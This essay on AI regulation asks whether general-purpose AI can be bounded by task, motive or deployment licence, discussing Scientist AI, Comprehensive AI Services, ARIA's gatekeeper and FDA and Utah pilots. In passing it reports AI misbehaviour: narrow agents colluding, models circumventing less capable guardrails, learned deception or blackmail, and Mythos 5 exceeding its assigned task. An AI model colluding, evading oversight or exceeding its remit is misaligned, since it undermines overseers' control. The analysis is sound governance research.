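A rule can cover far more than its drafters seem to expect, as one exchange about ControlAI's plan shows. When ControlAI presented *A Narrow Path* on an internet forum, a reader objected that its ban on AIs improving other AIs would be too unpopular to enact or, if softened, too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that it had limited the measure to "found systems", meaning AI that developers find through mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. It said the measure would therefore affect only a very small subset of AI activities and leave most harmless software alone.

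The definition of "found systems" would cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, because developers produce the numbers inside a language model by optimisation, adjusting them step by step to improve its predictions. The definition excludes spreadsheets and payroll programs.

This does not mean that ControlAI's measure would ban ChatGPT. It restricts using a found system to improve AI, and someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe is not doing that. Programming requests are harder to separate, because the same assistant can help to write a shopping website or a better training program for its successor. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large technology companies already credited AI with a substantial share of their code. To comply, a developer would have to let customers do the first kind of programming and reliably stop them from doing the second. ControlAI has reduced the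 number of programs its rule covers, but the rule still requires somebody to enforce a task bound on a general assistant.

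## Can a system be both general and bounded?

Advocates who want to keep general-purpose AI have to limit something other than the list of tasks. One option is to limit a system's actions, so that it might know about everything but be able to do very little. Another is to limit its motives. LawZero, a non-profit research organisation co-led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, holds that developers can separate understanding, "even of arbitrary depth and scope", from any preference about how the world turns out. If either idea works, a developer could offer a broad assistant and still give the regulator a meaningful bound. Researchers have proposed several such designs, but nobody has yet built a finished general assistant from any of them.

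### Bounded AI

The research group Convergence Analysis set out one design in its 2025 essay *Bounded AI might be viable*. The essay treats a system's abilities as separate quantities, so a system could score high on chemistry and low on persuasion. It describes a range between two thresholds, which it calls the "Goldilocks Zone". A system below this range is too weak to deliver much of what people hope for from superintelligence. The abilities of a system above it combine into a power to affect the world that has no known limit and that nobody can interrupt. The idea that systems within the range could deliver the main benefits is only a conjecture.

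A developer would describe each system by filling in a matrix. The rows separate effects inside the system's chosen field from effects outside it, and the columns ask how large the effects could be and whether people could stop them in time. For the essay's example of an AI lab assistant that searches for new drugs, the matrix might look like this:

| | How large could the effects be? | Could people stop them? |
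|---|---|---|
| Inside the lab | A bad reaction could damage equipment | Yes: a person or a conventional program approves each experiment first |
| Outside the lab | Small, if the system is poor at persuading people and cannot copy itself to other computers | Yes: animal and human trials come before any patient takes the drug |

The limits should be tighter outside the field, where the developer has less control. The developer also has to understand the field well enough to fill in the matrix, which for now rules out some ambitious uses, such as automating AI safety research as a whole.

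The essay's closest example to a general assistant is a program built into an operating system that does whatever unspecialised computer work the user wants. It would need "general computer-savviness", but not the kind that would let it get around its own safety measures. This distinction is hard to maintain, because even working out why a program lacks permission to open a file requires a good deal of knowledge about how permissions fail. The essay acknowledges the problem and calls a field high-risk when the abilities that bring benefits are hard to separate from those that do damage. Its examples include medical research and software for life-critical systems, which are among the uses people most want.

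The essay notes that OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but could not play perfect noughts and crosses, as evidence that a system can have one ability without another. It also says this unevenness may not last. A model that fails once may also succeed on another try, as the exam by Kelly and colleagues showed. AlphaFold is a better example because its design limits it to proteins, but it is not a general assistant. Bounded AI therefore keeps a bound on tasks and mostly gives up breadth within any one system.

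### Comprehensive AI Services

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed getting general capability from many systems instead of one. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "Comprehensive AI Services", a collection of systems that each deliver a limited result with limited time and resources. One might translate documents and another design circuit boards, while others develop new services as people ask for them. Eventually the collection could do everything a general agent could.

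Drexler thought a service could have broad knowledge. A good translator needs to know something about every subject, including law, cookery and football, to choose the right words. Its task is still only to turn one text into another, so broad knowledge and a narrow task are compatible in principle. Keeping a translator to this task is harder now that the best translators are general language models, because a model may answer a question in a document instead of translating it.

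Companies have sold separate AI services for translation and speech recognition for years, but most of the market has moved towards general models that can use tools. Some assistants pass parts of a job to specialised agents, but the same general model often runs most of those agents.

A regulator could license Drexler's services one at a time, with a task bound and a resource bound for each, but this would leave the collection unbounded. If a developer built a separate service for each of the 500 kinds of task in the earlier example, there would be 124,750 possible pairs of services and far more chains of three or more. A service that finds flaws in software and one that writes programs might each pass their tests, yet together they could produce a working attack.

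The services might also cooperate in ways nobody intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, warns that narrow agents with complementary skills could collude if this helped them reach their goals. Drexler argued that developers can make collusion difficult by training systems differently, restricting communication between them and having some check the work of others. This advice is reasonable, but a developer who follows it has to show how the services behave together, which is much more work than licensing a single service such as a translator.

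### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues prefer to remove the goals. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances", or ways of acting on the world. Unlike Aguirre's three properties, this list does not include generality, so a system without goals could be as general as its developer wanted.

The proposed "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If asked whether a new drug will damage the liver, the system might answer "4%". It cannot order the drug or run a trial, and it has no goals that persist from one question to the next. Each question has one correct probability given the theories and the data, so in principle the system has no room to choose an answer for its effect on the person asking.

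Scientist AI's training would also differ from a chatbot's. Developers train a chatbot to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers people like, which may teach it to flatter or deceive. Scientist AI's training data would distinguish "someone claimed that the drug is safe" from "the drug is safe". The system would then try to explain why people say things, without adopting their opinions or aims.

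This design limits the form of the output and keeps a tight resource bound, because the predictor itself has no tools, but it has no task bound. That is a serious gap for a regulator concerned about weapons, since an honest system with no goals could still estimate which of two poison recipes was more likely to work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists bioweapon design among the possible misuses and proposes a guardrail in which Scientist AI estimates the probability that an answer would cause harm and withholds the answer if that probability is too high.

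In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) tried to show that training is unlikely to give the predictor hidden goals. Their training method fits the predictor to a fixed set of data and never rewards it for what happens after someone uses an answer. To do serious harm despite the guardrail, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible predictors would do this and that nothing in the training favours those few. Given these assumptions, they prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is small.

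A simplified example shows why the assumptions matter. Suppose a disaster requires the predictor to misjudge 20 questions in the same direction, with a one in ten chance of misjudging each. The chance of all 20 errors is one in 10^20 if they are independent, but one in ten if a single fault causes them all. The theorem does not assume independent errors, but it requires that dangerous patterns of error be rare and that training not concentrate on them by accident.

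The result also covers only part of what a licence would need to cover. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They measure safety against the best conclusions anyone could draw from the data, so if the data contained no evidence of some hazard, a perfectly honest predictor could miss it. In the terms Clymer and colleagues use, the result is mainly an argument for trusting the system, with the guardrail as a control measure, and does not show that the system is unable to do harm.

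Bengio told 80,000 Hours that making AI honest requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. The data processing method is unfinished, because the 2026 paper specifies what the labelling step must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate the core components at scale. A nearer-term plan is to fine-tune an existing frontier model as a guardrail, which would be quicker but offer weaker assurances.

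### A mathematical limit on the risk of harm

A guardrail has to estimate risk without knowing which theory of the world is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the correct expert sees, so it is safer to listen to the most worried expert whose theory is still plausible.

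In slightly simplified notation, the result uses these symbols:

- H = 1 means that harm occurs.
- x is the current situation, including the action the AI proposes.
- D is all the data seen so far.
- τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the candidate theories, and T is the true one.
- P(T) is the probability given to the true theory before any data arrive.
- δ is the chance of failure that the developer accepts for the whole guarantee.
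- α is a cut-off between 0 and 1 for deciding which theories are plausible.
- S is the set of plausible theories. To find it, rank the theories by their probability given D. A theory belongs to S if its probability is at least α times the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it.

If α is less than δ × P(T), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment and in every situation:

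P(H = 1 | x, D, T) ≤ the largest value of P(H = 1 | x, D, τᵢ) for any τᵢ in S

The left side is the true probability of harm, which nobody can calculate because nobody knows T. The right side is the estimate from the most pessimistic plausible theory, which a computer could in principle calculate. The guardrail blocks the action if the right side is above some threshold.

Suppose an agent wants to update the software on a hospital's drug pumps. Two theories with a combined probability of 99.9% predict almost no risk. A third, with a probability of 0.1%, predicts a 30% chance of harm. The average risk is about 0.03%, so the update would pass a 1% threshold. The cautious rule uses the 30% figure and blocks the update. If the third theory is wrong, the hospital misses out on a harmless improvement.

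Bengio and colleagues found this kind of overcaution in a simple test. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options to collect high rewards, but any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a low α, the guardrail considered many theories and rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it allowed most actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories.

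The test also shows why a regulator should be careful about what a threshold applies to. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its threshold was a 10% risk per action. Over 25 actions at that risk, the chance of an explosion is about 93%. If an assistant answered 100 million requests a day and its guardrail allowed a one-in-a-million risk of harm per answer, it could cause 100 harmful outcomes a day without breaking the rule.

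The guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with P(T) above zero, because otherwise no positive α can be less than δ × P(T). This was easy to arrange in the exploding game, where the true setting was always one of only 1,024 possibilities. For an assistant that answers questions about anything, the true theory would have to cover chemistry, computer networks and the people who use its answers.

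Bengio and colleagues state this assumption openly. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft that the forum LessWrong rejected under its rule against AI-written posts, objects that checking the assumption for an open-ended system means checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of the original safety problem. The objection is sound despite its weak source, because a set of theories that leaves out the truth may still predict everyday events well and be wrong about a rare disaster. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem whether a guardrail could work with partial explanations, which might make one complete and correct theory unnecessary.

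### Guaranteed Safe AI and the gatekeeper

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a broader family of designs with three components. A world model predicts the effects of an action, a safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks whether the action or system would violate the specification. The harm bound is one attempt at a verifier.

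Dalrymple also designed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, whose original plan was to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world. For an electricity grid, ARIA's method would work roughly as follows:

1. General AI models help engineers to write a mathematical model of the grid, including demand and equipment failures, and to specify an acceptable probability of a blackout.
2. The developer adapts a powerful AI model into a controller that is easier to verify.
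3. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in every starting condition the grid model allows.
4. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and the operator installs the controller only if the proof is valid.

In the current version of the plan, ARIA adds that a monitor could check for signs that the real grid no longer matches the model, with a backup controller ready to take over.

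A proof offers much stronger evidence than testing because it covers every case in the grid model, while a test covers only a sample. An AI can find a long proof and a program can check it in seconds, but people still have to check that the model describes the real grid and that the specification sets the right requirements, such as how many blackouts a city should accept.

The gatekeeper approach limits the finished product to a task, but not the general models that help to build it. Customers would get a grid controller, not a general assistant. The developer could repeat the process for supply chains or clinical trials, using one general model to build many bounded products. But if a law required developers to bound the model itself, the general models used in the design work would need a licence too. The approach also doesn't make "help the user with whatever they ask" any easier to specify.

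ARIA has moved away from the original plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities ARIA had meant to fund. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop a general-purpose Safeguarded AI workflow and moved £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. By May 2026, ARIA also thought timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely.

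The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One idea is a firewall with a proof of correctness, to protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists £59 million in backing for the programme and shows that cybersecurity funding is still open. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Faster AI progress was one of the main reasons for the change of direction, so the change does not show that a gatekeeper is impossible. But Safeguarded AI is not proof that general AI can be bounded, because ARIA no longer plans to give the demonstration in its original form.

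### Proofs about ordinary software

Proof already works better for ordinary software than for AI models. ARIA notes that verified components, such as the operating-system core seL4, held up under sustained attack in an earlier American defence research programme, including on a crewed helicopter. The work needed to prove a program correct has tended to grow quickly with program size, but ARIA is betting that AI tools can change this.

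For example, a proof might show that a program never reads or writes memory that it should not, whatever input it receives. Attackers often use such memory errors to take control of a computer.

Proofs like this could make resource bounds much more convincing. A developer might prove that a sandbox sends data only to approved addresses, or that a spending limit always works. But proofs would not prevent mistakes like the one behind Anthropic's four incidents, because an operator can still give a correct sandbox program the wrong settings.

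These proofs also place no limit on what a model outputs. A memory error has an exact definition, and the checker can follow the program's instructions to see whether one could occur. A developer could prove that the software running a language model never makes such an error, and that software would still correctly deliver a recipe for poison if the model produced one.

Proving something about the network itself would help only partly. A proof about its inputs and outputs can show, for example, that a tiny change to a picture will not change the label the network gives it. ARIA points out that such proofs cannot establish physical safety, because a proof about harm needs a model of the world where the harm would happen. For a general assistant, that model would have to include whatever its users might do with an answer.

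The designs differ in where they put the limit:

| Design | What it bounds | What it gives up | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded AI | Each system's field and dangerous abilities | Breadth within one system | Narrow systems such as AlphaFold |
| Comprehensive AI Services | Each service's task and resources | A bound on the whole collection | Separate services, but no comprehensive collection |
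| Scientist AI | The form of the output and the means of acting | A task bound | Theory and early development |
| Safeguarded AI | Each finished product, by proof | A bound on the general models used to design it | Proof tools and research projects; no general gatekeeper |

### Do tools turn into agents?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system restricted to giving advice would lose out to one that could act. Having a human approve each step slows the system down, which can make its advice worthless in a business such as high-speed trading. Agents may also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how to use their computing time. A developer who forbids these actions gives up some of the system's ability as well as convenience.

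Events since 2016 have mostly supported Gwern's view of the incentives. Companies began with chatbots that answered questions and now sell assistants that use tools to work through long tasks. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, describes the main practical objection to Scientist AI as "the world wants agents". Gwern's argument suggests that developers would not stay within the bounds voluntarily, but it does not show that a bounded tool is impossible. A law could change the incentives by letting companies sell bounded tools and refusing licences for riskier agents.

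Bengio's reply is to put any agency outside the predictor, in ordinary code that people can inspect. The code would propose actions, and the predictor would estimate their risks before any were taken. Wiblin reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, but that critics doubt the approach is technically sound and think it may arrive too late. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the published safety case does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor. A developer could not yet rely on that safety case to license such an agent.

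People also disagree about whether the line between tools and agents is clear enough to write into law. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one reader gave the example of a program that only rates chess moves, which becomes a chess player when combined with a rule to play the highest-rated move. Another replied that training still matters, because a system rewarded for raising a company's share price over several years is much more likely to become a dangerous agent than one trained to give accurate ratings, even if somebody could later build an agent around either. A third said that if agency makes learning more efficient, a tool might need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra computation could bring back some of the agency.

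The reply about training seems right, and it gives a regulator a reason to ask how a developer trained a system as well as what the system does. But it only supports a lower estimate of the risk, while a bounded-operation rule requires developers to demonstrate that a system stays within its declared bounds.

### Limited models inside larger systems

The chess example also shows how a limited model can gain abilities from the software around it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how this could happen to Scientist AI. A user writes a program that repeatedly prompts Scientist AI to predict what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the predicted action and feeds back the result. Each answer is only a prediction, but the program and Scientist AI together pursue the goal. The user might not intend to create anything dangerous.

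*Bounded AI might be viable* accepts that the ability of the joint system is what matters. Adding tools can expand that ability, and monitoring or filters can shrink it, sometimes both at once in different areas. Developers can therefore impose some limits after training. The essay adds that the model must be too weak in certain respects to get around those limits. For example, a filter that stops a model with no knowledge of hacking may not stop one that hacks better than the filter's designers.

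A separate guardrail faces a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues say that it should be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or that AI may find ways around it. The developer of a very capable assistant would therefore need an equally capable guardrail, and would have to persuade the regulator that both were safe. Scientist AI is meant to be easier to trust as a guardrail because it has no goals, but this depends on training methods that nobody has demonstrated at the scale of the best assistants.

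A company that runs a model on its own computers can at least look for these combinations. It can limit how many queries a program sends, or refuse to connect the model to tools that carry out its answers. The company can enforce these resource bounds on the joint system with ordinary software, but they stop working if someone copies the model and runs it elsewhere.

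## Would licensing deployments instead of models avoid a ban?

Legislators may not have to wait for a general assistant with limits built into its design. They could allow general models and license what companies do with them. For the hospital that wants summaries of its discharge letters, this would work as follows:

1. An AI company trains a general-purpose model and may keep it without showing what the model cannot do.
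2. A medical software firm builds the summariser on that model and declares its task, input and resource bounds.
3. The firm tests the finished summariser and sends the results to a regulator.
4. The regulator licenses the summariser for that use only.
5. If the firm later wants the product to suggest treatments, it applies again.

The critics' premise about unforeseen tasks is much weaker here, because the firm only has to list the tasks of its own product. ControlAI's American application licence would work similarly, with declared purposes and sectors, except that the model would need a licence too. Regulators of medical devices, cars and aircraft already license particular uses, and all three have had to decide how to handle AI.

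### Medical devices

In US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. This intended use largely determines what evidence the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for. The agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a passage quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through the FDA process. So ChatGPT can answer a question about insulin without FDA authorisation, but a company that sold the same model as an insulin adviser would need it.

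The closest thing to an authorised language-model product by late 2026 was UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA cleared it in December 2025 as substantially equivalent to an older dose calculator. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes tight bounds. UpDoc is available only on prescription, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the method for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app works out the next instruction from the clinician's plan.

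UpDoc's maker may make certain changes without asking the FDA again, such as adding Spanish or a newly approved insulin, but the dosing logic must stay deterministic, so the same readings always produce the same dose. A major change to the intended use requires a new application, according to the FDA's clearance letter.

Whether this counts as authorising a language model is disputed. In June 2026 the company announced that UpDoc was the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models (McGuireWoods, *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, 2026). But in September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that was "generative AI-enabled". The FDA's summary of UpDoc mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model.

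Both statements could be true. An earlier FDA paper used the term "GenAI-enabled device" only where generative AI is integral to the device's output or function. In UpDoc the language model handles the conversation and a locked algorithm calculates the dose, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. The FDA therefore seems to have cleared a product that contains a language model without clearing a language model to make medical decisions. (When the company made its announcement, Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) was unsure whether it referred to the December clearance or a newer one. Steptoe assumes the former.)

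UpDoc's design makes the model's mistakes less dangerous but doesn't eliminate them. If a patient reports a glucose reading of 115 and the model records 150, the algorithm will calculate the dose for 150. Innolitics considers this kind of error the main remaining risk from the language model. Still, a firm can test for it far more easily than for bad medical advice in general, because each reading has one correct value.

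The FDA has started to consider products in which the model does more. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) summarises a discussion paper that the agency published in August 2026. The discussion paper accepts that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing to be practical. It suggests assessing such devices roughly as doctors are assessed, with standardised tests followed by checks in realistic settings. The FDA would evaluate the finished device, as configured for patients, rather than the underlying model alone.

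One of the ten proposed tests comes close to demonstrating a task bound. It would check whether a device stays within its scope when users try to trick it, manipulate it emotionally or lead it astray over a long conversation. A device that refused too much would also fail. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would make a licence easier to get, but the first patients would bear more of the risk.

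The paper also points out that a firm seeking a licence for a product built on another company's model may not know how the model works, and that the supplier may change it after the tests. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, but recognises that they have little incentive to. Unless the firm can get its supplier to promise a fixed version, its licence depends partly on the supplier's decisions.

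None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is for discussion and sets no expectations for applicants. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has let an AI system make a fairly routine medical decision. In January 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) used its power to relax state rules for a trial and signed a 12-month agreement with the start-up Doctronic. Doctronic's system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the medicine. The company limited it to 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program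 in Utah*.

The pilot covers only patients on stable treatment for chronic conditions. It excludes new diagnoses, higher-risk medicines and drugs that need regular laboratory tests (Medical Economics, 2026). The AI must pass a case to a physician if the patient mentions worrying symptoms or two drugs might interact. Ordinary software can enforce the list of drugs and the length of a renewal. Deciding whether a symptom is worrying requires more judgement, so that part of the bound depends more on the AI.

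At launch, the plan was for physicians to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could act alone. This is a sensible precaution, but the sample is small. Finding no mistakes in 250 renewals would show only, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate was below about 1.2%. Doctronic also told the state that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). Choosing a treatment is a different task from renewing one, so this figure is weak evidence of how often the system would miss a reason to stop a drug.

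TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, clinicians who reviewed the AI's recommendations agreed with most of them. This is encouraging, but a high overall rate of agreement can hide the most important cases, the rare ones in which renewing a prescription would do harm.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, and the state replied the next day (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). In May the state considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Without those records, a system may have to rely on patients to mention a new diagnosis or a recent hospital stay. An input bound that keeps data out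 can therefore make a medical product less safe.

### Driverless cars

The maker of a self-driving system declares the roads, speeds, weather and times of day it designed the system for. These limits are called the operational design domain. California's 2018 rules for selling driverless cars or putting them into service come very close to a bounded-operation rule. A manufacturer had to describe the domain in its application and certify that the car was incapable of driving itself outside it.

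The domains could differ a lot between companies. In September 2021 California let Cruise, then owned by General Motors, run a commercial service in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour. On the same day it let Waymo, Google's sister company, serve a larger area and use roads with speed limits up to 65, but only with a safety driver. Both could operate in rain and light fog.

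Waymo has expanded its domain in stages. It opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, won permission to charge for driverless rides around the clock in San Francisco in August 2023, and began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025. A licence with a narrow domain therefore did not stop the technology from developing. Waymo could earn money within its current limits while it collected evidence for wider ones, much as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for new aircraft.

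Driving also shows that a bounded product can cope with situations nobody listed. One of Google's early test cars encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom. No engineer had planned for that, but the car only had to steer and brake, and stopping was usually safe. A car can also check that it is inside its domain by comparing its position with a map. An assistant has no equivalent map of where chemistry homework ends and weapons design begins, and its possible answers vary much more than a car's possible actions.

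A self-driving car can stay inside its domain and still drive badly. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses on roads where they were allowed to drive. A regulator who licenses an AI product has to check both its bounds and its behaviour within them.

### Aviation

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, is more restrictive. It sorts AI into three levels. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, for instance by pointing out a runway to the pilot. At Level 2 a person and an AI system work as a team, and at Level 3 the AI acts largely by itself. EASA's 2024 concept paper gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2, and its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, is also limited to those levels.

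The proposal covers systems that learn from data through supervised or unsupervised learning. Supervised learning uses examples with the right answers attached, such as pictures in which someone has marked the runway, while unsupervised learning looks for patterns in data without such answers. The concept paper assumes that training finishes before the system enters service, so it leaves out AI that keeps learning in flight. EASA has left Level 3 and other techniques, including reinforcement learning (training by reward), for later.

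An applicant must also define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that its data cover them. For a runway detector, these might include the angle of approach, the light and the weather. A developer could not easily do this for a general assistant, since nobody can define the conditions for "any question a pilot might ask". EASA's approach therefore leaves room for useful AI in aircraft but, so far, little for general-purpose AI.

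### Restricting who may use a model

A regulator could also limit the users instead of the tasks. Anthropic did this voluntarily when it restricted Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, to partners in its Glasswing programme, as The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

This helps with requests whose danger depends on who is asking, such as one to break into a payroll system. A company that has checked its partners can at least know when such a request comes from a bank's security team. Prescription requirements for medicines apply the same idea.

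But vetting users does not keep the AI within bounds. The UK's AI Security Institute was about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could find, and Mythos 5 still went beyond the task the institute had set. Restricting users is also much easier when a company chooses whom to admit. Anthropic could check a hundred or so organisations one by one, but it could not reliably identify foreign nationals among hundreds of millions of Fable 5 users.

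### The gaps in a use licence

Licensing deployments would avoid a ban on general-purpose models. It would also allow narrow products such as the discharge-letter summariser, which a strict rule about models would have stopped. But it has three large gaps, and the third brings back the original objection.

The developer still has the general model and can use it internally. The hacking incidents of 2026 happened during tests, so a law that covered only commercial deployments would not have applied to them. Licensing would also be unlikely to restrain anyone who stole the model. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that if a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), malicious users can remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power. A use licence therefore works best for models that stay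 on their developers' computers.

Lawmakers also have to decide how to treat uses that nobody has licensed. If all such uses are unlawful, a café owner who asks a model to translate a menu and the company that provides the translation both break the law. This would ban general assistants. If only listed high-risk uses need a licence, roughly as under the EU AI Act, assistants stay on sale but can cause harm in areas the list leaves out, such as mental health. Nearly a quarter of language-model users in a study cited by MedTech Dive had used a model for mental health, and consumer chatbots fall outside the FDA's authority.

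Medicine partly solves this problem by allowing "off-label" use. American doctors may use an authorised device for a purpose its maker did not declare, although the maker may not promote that purpose. This lets doctors discover new uses without waiting for a licence. But it depends on a trained professional taking responsibility for the decision, and most people use a general assistant without one.

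An open-ended assistant is itself a deployment. If OpenAI applied for a licence to offer ChatGPT to the public, it would have to declare what ChatGPT was for, and the regulator would face the same choice between a list of uses that is too narrow and one that excludes almost nothing. Health features have already blurred the line between a general assistant and a regulated medical product. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, McCarty (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, thought that professional use could bring the company under FDA oversight.

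The FDA's discussion paper ranks products by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do, which suggests a possible way to avoid a ban. Without listing tasks, a regulator could license an assistant to give information on any subject but not to take actions with severe consequences. But the FDA also counts some information as high-risk, such as advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, and notes that a harmless conversation can drift into telling the patient what to do. The assistant would still have to recognise when it had gone beyond what its licence allowed.

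### Uses, models or companies?

People who want AI regulation disagree about whether it should apply to uses, models or companies. The main case for regulating uses is that harm depends on the setting and that this approach leaves developers free to experiment. Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted the EU to focus on high-risk applications partly for this reason.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object that some of the worst faults arise during training. For instance, a model might learn to deceive people, and its users would have little chance of noticing, so it makes no sense to ask a customer to assess whether an AI system will blackmail them.

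They also argue that rules about uses can burden far more people than rules about developers. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected someone's access to a job or to services such as banking. It defined a "decision" so broadly that an employer who used a language model to draft a job advertisement might have needed both a plan and an assessment.

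The best reply is that Texas could have written a narrower bill that covered only the final decision to hire someone or refuse a loan. That bill would not apply to the advertisement, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that assessments might be reasonable for such decisions. This reply addresses the complaint about paperwork but not the one about training.

Rules about models put the work on the few companies that can fix those faults, and don't burden users. But it is hard to decide which models to cover. Most proposals use the amount of training computation, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think this measure is already failing. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, could beat many leading models at programming and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 1047. Reasoning models also do better when they spend more computation on a problem, which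 training computation doesn't measure. And a hundred small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one.

The Center for Data Innovation points out that legislators can update a threshold. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and lets the Commission change the threshold. The Center wants Congress to require a similar definition based on capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that training computation will remain a poor guide however often officials revise the threshold. If the law instead applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. This is a strong argument against using dangerous capabilities as a trigger, but it is weaker against ControlAI's rule, under which a developer that didn't look would have no safety case and so could not deploy the model.

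Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies. In their example, the law would apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. The law could cover everything risky that such a company does, including how it guards its secrets, vets its staff and uses its models internally. They compare AI companies with banks, whose failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI services likewise depend on continuous monitoring by the companies that run them.

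This fills the first gap in a use licence better than either alternative. But spending, too, is only a proxy for danger. Ball expects any expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year or so. On that estimate, if a covered developer spent $1 billion on a capability, a smaller company could soon reproduce it for around $100 million, well below the trigger. Ball replies that new capabilities usually appear first at the largest developers, so regulators who watch them get a "preview" of what others will soon have. That gives society time to prepare, but it does not stop the smaller company from reproducing the capability.

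Another worry is that a few large firms would control their own regulator. The executive branch has considered a self-regulatory organisation for AI, whose rules would legally bind all leading developers. Critics expect it either to serve the industry's interests or to stifle the industry with rules. Lawfare replies that every kind of regulation runs these risks, and that government supervision and careful design of the organisation can limit both. Ball prefers competing private bodies, authorised by government, that certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

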